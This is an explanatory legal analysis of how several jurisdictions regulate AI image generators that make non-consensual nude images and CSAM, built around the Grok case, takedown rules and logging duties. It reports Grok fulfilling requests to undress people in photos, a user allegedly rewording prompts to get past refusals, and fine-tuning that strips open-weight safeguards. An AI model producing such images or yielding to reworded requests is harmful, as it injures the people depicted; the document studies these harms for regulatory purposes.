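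In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court published a ruling in favor of a provider whose chatbot had given a man wrong information about a university campus and told him he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that a model can't make a binding promise and that the chatbot's statement did not count as a promise by the company. It also refused to apply strict product liability, so the man had to prove fault. He failed to do so because the company had warned users about errors and had taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

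That ruling is less helpful to a provider whose model makes sexual images. The court distinguished ordinary mistakes from legally prohibited content, which providers have a strict duty to review. China's Civil Code also expressly forbids using information technology to forge a person's likeness. A Chinese woman in the colleague's position could therefore rely on a recognised right, and her dispute with the provider would be about how carefully it had tried to prevent the picture.

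German courts have been more willing to hold operators responsible for automated statements. In 2024, a court in Kiel held a business information portal responsible for a false, automatically generated report that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The portal was responsible because it had chosen to use the software. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely wrote on X that the campaign group Campact received public money. The court attributed the statement to xAI because Grok's account had published it.

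On that reasoning, xAI would struggle to deny responsibility for the pictures that the same account posted in January. German law also lets victims obtain an order against repetition without proving fault, but they must prove fault to get damages. A picture that only the user receives is a harder case, because the company hasn't published anything in its own name.

A Munich court's November 2025 ruling may help there. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. Applied to nudification, the same reasoning would make the provider responsible for an image produced by the prompt "take her clothes off", even in a private chat. It would leave more room to blame a user like Harwood if he did reword his requests to get past Grok's refusals.

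## What must a provider do before anyone complains?

Regulators can require a provider to anticipate misuse and prepare for it, whereas a victim can sue only after a picture exists. In Britain, the European Union, China and Australia, a provider can break the law by preparing badly, even if no victim complains. What triggers the duty varies. British duties depend mostly on whether users can share content with one another. The EU has one set of duties for the largest platforms and, since 2 December 2026, a ban on supplying certain image-generating systems without adequate safeguards. China's duties apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public, and Australia's depend on what a service is able to generate. These differences matter most when a user has generated a picture of someone but has not shared it.

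### Britain's duty to assess risk

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires any service on which users share content to assess how illegal material could reach people there and to reduce that risk. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says X must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. X must also take proportionate measures to stop users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM and NCII, and manage the risk of people using the service to commit the related offences. It also needs systems to minimise how long such content stays online. These duties took effect in March 2025, nine months before requests to Grok surged.

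A company must also update its assessment before it makes a significant change to its product, as Ofcom (2026) pointed out when it opened its case against X. Adding Grok's photo editor to X looks like a significant change, so the case may depend on what X's staff wrote before the launch about requests to undress people in photos, and what they did about those requests.

"Proportionate" is vague, so Ofcom publishes codes of practice with measures that companies can take to comply. In January it gave three examples: complaint channels that are easy to find, properly trained moderators, and systems designed to take illegal content down quickly. All three deal with content that already exists, so they suit a social network better than an image generator, which can refuse to make the picture. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against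 illegal intimate images and deepfakes, but it again focused on how such images spread. Ministers received further draft changes to the codes on 16 November, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).

### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The investigation was still open at the last update to the case page, on 14 October, but Ofcom had narrowed it to the duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that X hadn't verified as belonging to adults could still reach age-restricted pornography, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its system, and Ofcom dropped the duties towards children from the investigation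 without deciding whether X had breached them. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious and continuing breaches, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom (2026) says it is unlikely to seek blocking routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

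Ofcom had used the Online Safety Act against a nudification service before the Grok scandal. By January 2026 it had issued six fines, including one to an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks. Ofcom could fine the site for this without deciding whether it should have offered nudification at all.

### The gap around private chatbots

The standalone Grok service raises the same difficulty. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* says the Act covers services on which users share content, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Even if a chatbot belongs to one of these groups, the Act may not cover everything it generates.

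If the man makes a nude image of his colleague in a private session that involves no internet search, the Act requires the service to check that he is an adult, but not to refuse his request. If the same model posts the picture in a thread on X, X must already have taken proportionate measures to keep people from seeing it. In February, Ofcom was therefore considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks, but said it couldn't investigate the making of illegal images. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) called this a "chatbot blind spot".

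The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since amended the Online Safety Act so that ministers can close the gap by making regulations on illegal AI-generated content, but they haven't used this power yet (Clyde & Co, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*). On 8 December the government opened a consultation on which services the regulations should cover and what they should require. It closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposals extend to image, video and audio generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess the risk that their own service produces illegal content, which suits generative AI better than a duty about what users encounter.

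In March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to oppose the amendment in the Commons. Clyde & Co's summary lists such an offence in the final Act, but the government's announcement mentions only the power to regulate, so it is unclear whether the amendment survived.

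Data protection law may apply to private pictures sooner. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. Ofcom says the investigation covers the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A recognisable portrait is personal data, and a service that feeds it to a model is using that data even if nobody else sees the result. This approach protects the colleague well but offers little against pictures of an invented child, which may involve no identifiable person's data.

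### The EU's duties for very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the serious risks that arise from their services, including the spread of illegal content. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The European Commission enforces these duties and opened an investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026.

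X had by then told the public very little about the risk. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the company's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk. Across the reports, X sought to protect minors mainly by checking ages and keeping children off parts of the platform, which does nothing for a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

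X could argue that its reports concerned the social network, and that Grok is a different service. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system" that X had to assess. This is persuasive for the @Grok account, which read users' posts and answered them in public, but less obviously so for pictures that somebody makes on Grok's own website and never posts. Her article is an opinion piece based on a forthcoming study, and the Commission had not decided the case when she published it on 3 December.

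The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published the same day about another company, suggests how closely the Commission reads risk reports. It concerns fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed the specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated impersonations of public figures. The Commission also objected that Meta had failed to learn from experience, although the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports.

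If the Commission applies the same standard to X, a general entry about CSAM won't be enough. X should have considered the method people were likely to use, which was a one-line request to the chatbot under somebody's photograph. But the process is slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings 32 months later. At that pace, it would reach the same stage with X in September 2028. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

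National courts can move faster. The Dutch court that heard xAI's arguments in March reportedly ordered the company to stop Grok from making sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a daily penalty for noncompliance. Such an order requires a result, not just the reasonable effort required by the Digital Services Act, but it binds only the companies in the case.

### What the EU has banned since 2 December

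The EU's newer rule applies to supplying a system, regardless of the system's size or who sees the pictures. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the AI Act did not include the rule. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

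One prohibition covers AI systems that generate or alter lifelike pictures, video or sound depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in explicit sexual activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the generation. The other covers systems that generate CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. It makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that this defence protects, for example, medical or scientific work.

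A provider that puts a system on the EU market breaks the ban in either of two situations. The simpler one is when the system is intended to make the prohibited material. A nudifier site breaks the ban in this way even if its filters stop some requests.

The test for a general image service has more parts, and all of them must be met. The prohibited picture must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the provider designed, trained or presented the system, and a user must be able to get it without significant technical modification. The test also requires that the provider lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that it observes or learns about from reports. A service that could make a fake nude is therefore lawful if its safeguards are good enough.

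The introduction to the regulation gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They can meet this standard and still let some prohibited images through. In OpenAI's tests with its own hostile prompts, about one sexual prompt in 200 still produced a prohibited image that reached the user, and few providers publish a comparable figure. But a provider would struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate if its service fulfils plain requests to undress a stranger that its competitors' services refuse.

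"Demonstrably" may be the most demanding word, because a provider can't demonstrate low failure rates without testing. The regulation helps by treating red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce prohibited content, as a legitimate use of a system that might generate CSAM. This exception applies only where national law offers the defence.

For open-weight models, the regulation takes account of how the developer released the system. A developer that can't change downloaded copies doesn't have to respond to a new jailbreak the way a website operator could. Its original safeguards still have to be adequate, but users can often remove them. Creţu and colleagues needed only 1,000 pictures of children to undo most of the effect of filtering a model's training data. The developer may not be responsible if that counts as a significant technical modification, but otherwise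 few open-weight image models will be safe to release in the EU.

### What the ban leaves out

Most of the pictures that made Grok notorious would probably fall outside the prohibition on NCII. The regulation limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if they show none of these parts and no explicit sexual activity. A bikini picture that an X user requested to humiliate a woman may therefore be lawful to generate under the AI Act, even without her consent. The drafters wanted to protect uses such as virtual fitting rooms. They could have done so by making consent the test for all sexualised pictures, but a classifier can identify an exposed breast far more easily than an intention to humiliate.

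The prohibition on NCII also doesn't cover cartoonish and physically impossible bodies, or edits to an existing intimate picture that neither make it more revealing nor change the sexual activity it shows. A service may therefore brighten a real nude photograph of somebody's former partner, even though that person never agreed.

The ban also applies to "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, but only if they use it to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a man who makes a fake nude image of his colleague at home is a matter for criminal law, though the provider of the system he used can still be in breach of the ban.

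According to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized businesses. Cuatrecasas notes that the 2026 changes extended this concession to somewhat bigger firms. A nudifier site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore pay at most €70,000 per fine. An order to leave the market would hurt such a business more, if an authority can find its operator.

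Only the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, can enforce the ban against an AI system if its provider also developed the underlying model or if the system is built into a very large platform. Grok appears to meet both conditions. A national authority would normally enforce the ban against a nudifier site that uses someone else's model. The Commission is also looking at companies that help nudifier apps find customers, and has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the apps from spreading, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

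Providers must comply before they know exactly how the Commission will interpret the text. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the prohibitions and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. It adds that companies can still export systems that the EU bans at home.

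Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it wasn't vigorously enforcing the ones it had. The question is fair for X, which already had to assess and reduce the risks from its service, but less so for a small nudifier site that delivers its pictures privately. Such a site has too few users for the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties, and it may never publish anything that other people could report.

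### China's rules for content producers

China began regulating private output three years earlier by treating the provider as the producer of what its model generates. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who provides text, image, audio or video generation to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt research that isn't made available to the public. Obscene content is forbidden whether or not the user shares it, so the question of sharing that stopped Ofcom doesn't arise.

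Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The developers of Alien Chat had done neither, which the trial court counted against them.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer.

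China's limit on wrong refusals is unusual, because British and EU law require proportionate or reasonable measures and let the provider decide how many lawful requests it can block. But the Chinese limit is loose. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, wrongly refusing 5 per cent of the lawful ones would block almost 500,000 a day. The pass marks also cover many subjects at once, including politics and discrimination, so a model could pass comfortably while handling sexual requests badly.

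The Hangzhou ruling on the chatbot's campus error showed that a provider isn't liable for every mistake just because the regulator considers it a producer.

Companion services like Alien Chat have been subject to additional rules since 15 July 2026. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It barred them from generating obscene content and made the provider responsible for safety from design until the service closes. It also required a security assessment when a provider launches such features, and another when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Alien Chat, with 116,000 registered users, would have needed the first assessment but might never have grown large enough to need the second.

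The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. They refer to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection, and otherwise let the authorities issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

### Australia's standard for what a service can make

Since December 2024, Australia has had a binding industry standard that explicitly covers generative AI. It applies to services that can generate the most serious kinds of material, including CSAM and terrorist propaganda, and to platforms that distribute models. Providers of the riskiest image generators must test their models for such misuse and reduce the risks they find. The duty depends on what the model can do, so a provider can't avoid it by keeping each user's pictures private.

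The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has used these powers against nudification. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose nudify services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The Commissioner said people had used them to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. In November the company blocked Australian users, but the services remained available elsewhere. This was quicker than the proceedings against X in Britain and the EU, but the case may have been easier because the company was small and the images showed children.

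This standard covers CSAM and other extreme material, so it would not have helped the colleague in the portrait. Australia deals with intimate images of adults mainly through orders to remove them. Companies that breach the standard risk civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million (the regulator's 2025 figure).

The table compares the regimes. To test whether each one covers private output, it uses the example of a realistic nude image of the colleague that only the user sees.

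| Regime | Who has the duty | Does the private nude count? | Standard of care | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content duties | Services where users share content, and search services | No, though the service may need age checks | Proportionate measures based on a suitable risk assessment | Greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK data protection law | Companies that decide how to use personal data | Yes | Lawful, fair and transparent use, with appropriate safeguards | Greater of £17.5 million and 4% of worldwide turnover |
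| EU Digital Services Act, risk duties | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Unsettled | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act ban | Anyone who supplies such a system in the EU | Yes | No system intended for the purpose; reasonable and adequate safeguards in others | Greater of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover (the lower for small firms) |
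| China's Interim Measures | Anyone who offers generation to the public in mainland China | Yes | The responsibility of a content producer | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
| Australia's industry standard | Services able to generate the most serious material | No, but CSAM does | Testing the model and reducing the risks found | A$49.5 million (2025) |

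## What must a provider do once it is told of a prohibited image?

Even a well-prepared service will sometimes produce a prohibited image. Suppose the colleague finds a fake nude of herself on X a week after the man made it with another company's image service. Many countries have laws that set out what X must do if she reports the post, but few laws specify what the image service must do if she writes to it.

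### A procedure designed for hosts

A large host stores more files than its staff could check, so the law excuses it for files it doesn't know about, provided it acts when told about one. A valid notice identifies the file and explains what is wrong with it. The host can then no longer claim it didn't know about the file, and has a limited time to remove it. If it does nothing, it loses its legal protection or risks a penalty.

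The best-known example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A host that promptly removes a file after a copyright owner's notice doesn't have to pay damages for the user's infringement. Until recently, US federal law had no similar procedure for intimate images of adults. Section 230 generally protected hosts whether or not they acted on a complaint, so victims had to rely on companies to remove images voluntarily.

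Notice and takedown works best when the victim can find the file and removing it ends most of the harm. A man who uses a generator to make a prohibited image of a colleague may keep it to himself, and then she has no file to report. If she does find it, the provider can delete its copy, but he can enter the same prompt again and get another image within a minute.

Grok's public edits add to the work of reporting and removing images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image, and estimated that about 3 per cent produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Those roughly 1,500 conversations, or about 40 a day, came from only a sample of Grok's activity. A thread with five successive edits contains five different files, and a victim who wants them all removed may have to report each one. Private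 individuals made up 22.7 per cent of the targets, and few of them can pay someone to search for such posts.

Notifying the company behind an image generator can still help a victim, because the company then knows about a particular picture and about a weakness that other users can exploit. If the company doesn't fix that weakness, the next victim will have a stronger case.

### What a notice could require of a generator

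| Action | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete stored copies | Removes the picture from the service and from the man's history there | He may have saved it elsewhere |
| Add the picture's hash to a blocklist | Stops anyone from uploading the same file for further edits, and helps other companies to block it | A newly generated picture won't match |
| Refuse sexual edits of her face | Prevents new pictures of her, whoever asks | The service must store data about her face, and will confuse some people |
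| Suspend the account | Interrupts this user | He can open another account, and other users are unaffected |
| Withdraw a fine-tuned model | Stops the service from running a model trained to imitate her | Downloaded copies still work |

Refusing edits of her face would help the colleague most, but it is also the hardest measure to run. The service would turn her portrait into a numerical template and compare it with every face that users upload. Suppose it receives 10 million photographs a day, protects 10,000 people and wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. It would make 100 billion comparisons a day and get about 100,000 false matches. If it refused every edit of those photographs, it would turn away many innocent users. If it refused only sexual edits, and one edit in 1,000 was sexual, the mistakes would affect about 100 requests a day. The list of protected faces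 would then work as a stricter check for people whom users had already targeted. But the colleague would have to trust the company that harmed her to hold a template of her face.

All five measures leave other women unprotected unless the company also fixes the weakness that her letter revealed. The EU's new ban encourages this by requiring a provider's safeguards to correct misuse that the provider learns about from reports. To fix the weakness, the company would find the request that produced her picture, work out why its checks allowed it, and test similar requests.

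### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a removal procedure for intimate images and gave platforms a year to prepare. The victim, or somebody she authorises, must send a written request containing:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant details
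- contact information

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after a valid request. The person making the request doesn't have to own the copyright or know who made the image. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

The procedure covers generated pictures as well as real ones, but only if they meet the Act's definition of an intimate image. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that bikini and lingerie pictures technically don't. Many of the pictures Grok posted in January would therefore fall outside the duty, although a platform can remove them under its own rules.

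The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the procedure since 19 May 2026. In its business guidance, the FTC tells platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and says victims don't have to report duplicates separately. It also recommends giving each request a tracking number and telling the person who made it the outcome. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation.

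Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including X, Meta and Alphabet, to remind them of the law. The FTC (2026) then sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. In September, the agency used *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to invite complaints about platforms that had neither removed a picture nor responded within 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December.

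### Is a chatbot a covered platform?

A service open to the public can fall under the Act if it primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, as X does, or if it publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The U.S. Congress excluded broadband providers, email and most sites whose content is chosen mainly by their operators.

X must therefore handle requests about pictures that the @Grok account posts there. A standalone chatbot fits the definition much less easily. Private conversations with a model are hardly a forum, and a company that forbids nudification could argue that occasional failures aren't part of its regular business. A chatbot with a public gallery of users' pictures would come closer, at least if the gallery were a main part of the service.

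A nudifier site fits the second part of the definition better, because it makes its money from such images. In its letters of 20 May, the FTC (2026) said it had reason to believe that the recipients were covered platforms and lacked a way for victims to request removal. It quoted both parts of the definition without specifying which applied, and stated that the letters were not a formal determination.

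Even if a court agrees with the agency, the Act may do little about private output. A victim can request the removal of a picture "published on the covered platform", but a site that sends a picture to one customer may not have published it. Such a site could provide a proper form for removal requests and still have nothing that the Act requires it to remove.

### Europe's exemption and India's shorter deadlines

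Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is exempt from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The Act doesn't set a fixed number of hours. A notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must give the uploader reasons for a removal, and most platforms, apart from small ones, must let the uploader appeal.

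The exemption protects a host that stores information provided by a user. It fits the portrait the man uploads, but the finished picture raises the same question in Europe as under Section 230. Even if the exemption does not apply, the colleague would need a claim under national or EU law.

Data protection law can give the person shown in a prohibited image a claim against the provider. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to defend against such a claim by showing that they removed the content promptly. In that case, an unknown person had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

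The court held that the marketplace's operator was a controller of the personal data in its advertisements, meaning it helped decide why and how the data were used. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) explains that the operator therefore could not use the hosting exemption to avoid responsibility for breaches of data protection law. The operator should have identified advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them, and checked whether the advertiser was the person shown or had her explicit consent.

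Lawyers disagree about how far the Russmedia ruling reaches. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads it as applying to any platform with enough control over the personal data in users' posts. Another firm, VISCHER, argues in *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) that those who see it as the end of notice and takedown have misunderstood the court's reasoning. This argument helps image generators less than marketplaces, because a generator feeds the portrait into its own model. If that use was unlawful, it remains so even if the provider deletes the resulting image after a complaint.

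India instead prioritizes speed. Amended rules that took effect in February 2026 reportedly give platforms three hours to act on a court or government order, down from 36. For a person's complaint about intimate images of them, the limit reportedly fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its protection from liability for users' content. A two-hour limit can help stop a picture from spreading, but it leaves a small company with no night staff little chance to check whether a complaint is genuine.

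### Reporting the same pictures in two ways

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X handled notices before the US removal duty existed. The researchers generated five nude pictures of women who don't exist, and used face recognition and image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. Then, posing as the women, they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity.

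X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, after 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts that posted them. The other 25 posts, reported for nudity, were still online three weeks later, and X had taken no action against their accounts. Both groups contained the same pictures, so the content of the pictures can't explain the difference. X handled reports about the same woman in batches, so the 25 reports weren't fully independent tests, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

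The legal threat behind a copyright notice is the most plausible reason for the gap, but the two types of report also differed in other ways. The copyright message contained formal legal statements, which the researchers had added after a shorter version failed in an earlier trial. The nudity form required official identification, and the invented women may have been less convincing on it than real victims would be. The audit covered only one platform and only pictures of young white women.

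Copyright complaints are a poor substitute for a dedicated removal procedure, even though X responded to them quickly. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that the DMCA was written for copyright holders, and a woman doesn't usually own the copyright in a photograph that somebody else took. X also gives the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the man she is afraid of.

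Later checks have looked at whether platforms let people report images, not whether they remove them. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 apps and platforms in the week before the May 2026 deadline and found some way to report such images on all but Apple's App Store. Bluesky appeared to require an account, although the FTC's guidance asks platforms to make reporting easy for people without one. X had added a reporting option that named the Act. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 removal test and published the results since the deadline, so it is unclear whether X now acts on those reports.

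Another comparison, *Mapping the Burden* by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, found that seven large platforms tend to keep a reported image visible while they check the report, and that most tell people little about what they remove.

European evidence also suggests that platforms handle clear-cut legal claims best. Under the Digital Services Act, national authorities can appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices platforms must prioritise. In interviews for *There is literally zero funding* (2026), one flagger reported a very high success rate and said that intellectual property is "a little more black and white" than some other content. Another said that platforms were slow to delete accounts that specialise in linking to illegal content elsewhere. These accounts come from only a few organisations and do not measure removal rates.

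Removing images from large platforms may also shift some of the trade to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums around the time when Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Both sharing of and requests for sexual deepfakes increased relative to other kinds of pornography on the same forums. The two events were too close together for the study to separate their effects, and the Act's removal duty did not take effect until a year later.

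### False notices

A fast procedure also helps people who want to remove lawful content. Somebody could report a consenting performer's pictures out of spite, or call an embarrassing but lawful photograph a deepfake. Techdirt objects that the US Act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal to people whose posts are removed, and doesn't punish bad-faith requests. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself.

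The Act's incentives favour removal. A platform that wrongly keeps a picture risks a penalty of up to $53,088, but it is immune from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith, based on facts that make a violation apparent. Even a 1 per cent chance of the full penalty has an expected cost of about $531, far more than most posts earn. The real chance is probably much smaller, because the FTC can't pursue every missed request and the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply". Still, a cautious company has little financial reason to keep a disputed post.

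Supporters of quick removal can reply that leaving up a fake nude is a more serious mistake than removing a lawful picture. A platform can restore the lawful picture the next day, but the colleague can't make people forget the fake or delete the copies they saved. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours, well before the 48-hour limit.

That is a good reason to hide a reported picture at once, but it doesn't justify denying the uploader an appeal. A platform could hide the picture, tell the uploader and decide within a few days whether to restore it. Other laws already contain some of the missing protections. The DMCA lets uploaders send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. The EU requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones.

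The harm from a false notice depends on how the image generator's provider responds. If a politician's notice could make the service refuse every picture of him, he could block satire. If it only made the service refuse sexual edits of his photographs, a false notice would do other users very little harm. The provider would need to check a notice more carefully before suspending an account, since an innocent customer could lose years of work.

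### Keeping a picture down

Takedown leaves the victim to watch for new copies. Li, the audit's lead author, says in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that survivors still have to search for the pictures, report them and start again when they reappear. In trials before their main test, Li and colleagues found that reporting one copy of a picture on X didn't remove a second copy, even when the same account had posted both. A stay-down duty would make the platform watch for new copies instead.

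The US Act doesn't clearly require a platform to block copies that somebody uploads later, and the FTC only asks companies to "consider" using hashes to do so. It also suggests sharing hashes of images of adults with StopNCII.org, and of minors with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that other platforms can block the same files. The meaning of "reasonable efforts" to find existing copies is also uncertain, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

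The main objection to stay-down is that a platform must scan everybody's uploads to find one person's picture. Techdirt doubts whether even the Act's limited duty to find duplicates is constitutional. Defenders can answer that comparing files with a short list of reported pictures is much less intrusive than judging every upload. EU law makes a similar distinction. It forbids general monitoring duties, but in 2019 the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal, provided Facebook didn't have to assess each post afresh.

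Hash matching can also wrongly flag pictures, because a hash doesn't show whether the woman later consented or whether a journalist is showing a blurred copy as evidence. Such mistakes should be rare for intimate pictures, and platforms could handle them through appeals. Evasion is more common, because users can edit a picture until its hash no longer matches.

A generator makes it almost effortless to evade a stay-down rule written for files, because the next picture of the colleague will be a new file even if it looks much the same. The provider could follow the rule by deleting her picture and blocking its hash, yet still sell a near-copy to the next customer who uploads her portrait. To protect her, the rule would have to cover new sexual pictures of the same person, and the provider could comply only by checking each picture before releasing it.

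## What must a provider record, review and report?

A provider that checks each image before releasing it must decide how much of what it learns about its users to keep. If a man uses the service to make a fake nude of a colleague and she finds it, she will want to know who made it. The provider may be the only company that can tell her, and only if it kept a record. But the log that identifies him also contains the private requests of everyone else who used the service that week.

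### What each record can prove

| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and uploaded photograph | What the user asked for, and whose face he supplied | What he meant, if the wording was ambiguous |
| Finished picture, or its hash | That this service generated this file | Whether he saved or shared it |
| Filter scores and decisions | Whether a check flagged the request, and what happened next | Whether any employee knew |
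| Model version and system prompt | Which safeguards were running that day | Whether better ones were available |
| Account, payment, IP address, device ID | Which account made the request, and roughly where | Who was at the keyboard |

These records can help either side in a lawsuit. xAI alleges that Terry Harwood kept rewording requests that Grok had refused, which would be hard to prove without a log of the refusals. A log showing that Grok immediately fulfilled another user's one-line request would help that user's victim.

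When an app sends its users' requests to another company's model, the model's developer may see only the app's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, guidance for app operators, therefore asks them to link every upload to a user and to send each request with a "safety identifier", a fixed code for each user made by scrambling an email address or username. OpenAI can then tell the operator which user caused a problem without learning who that user is. Without the code, OpenAI may have to choose between blocking the whole app and blocking no one.

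No general US law sets how long a provider must keep prompts. By default, OpenAI has kept its abuse-monitoring logs of developers' traffic for up to 30 days. The colleague found her picture after a week, so a 30-day log would still identify the account. If she had found it after two months, the log might be gone. A request to delete everything about her could also destroy her best evidence, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require platforms to preserve a copy for her.

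### From an automatic flag to a person

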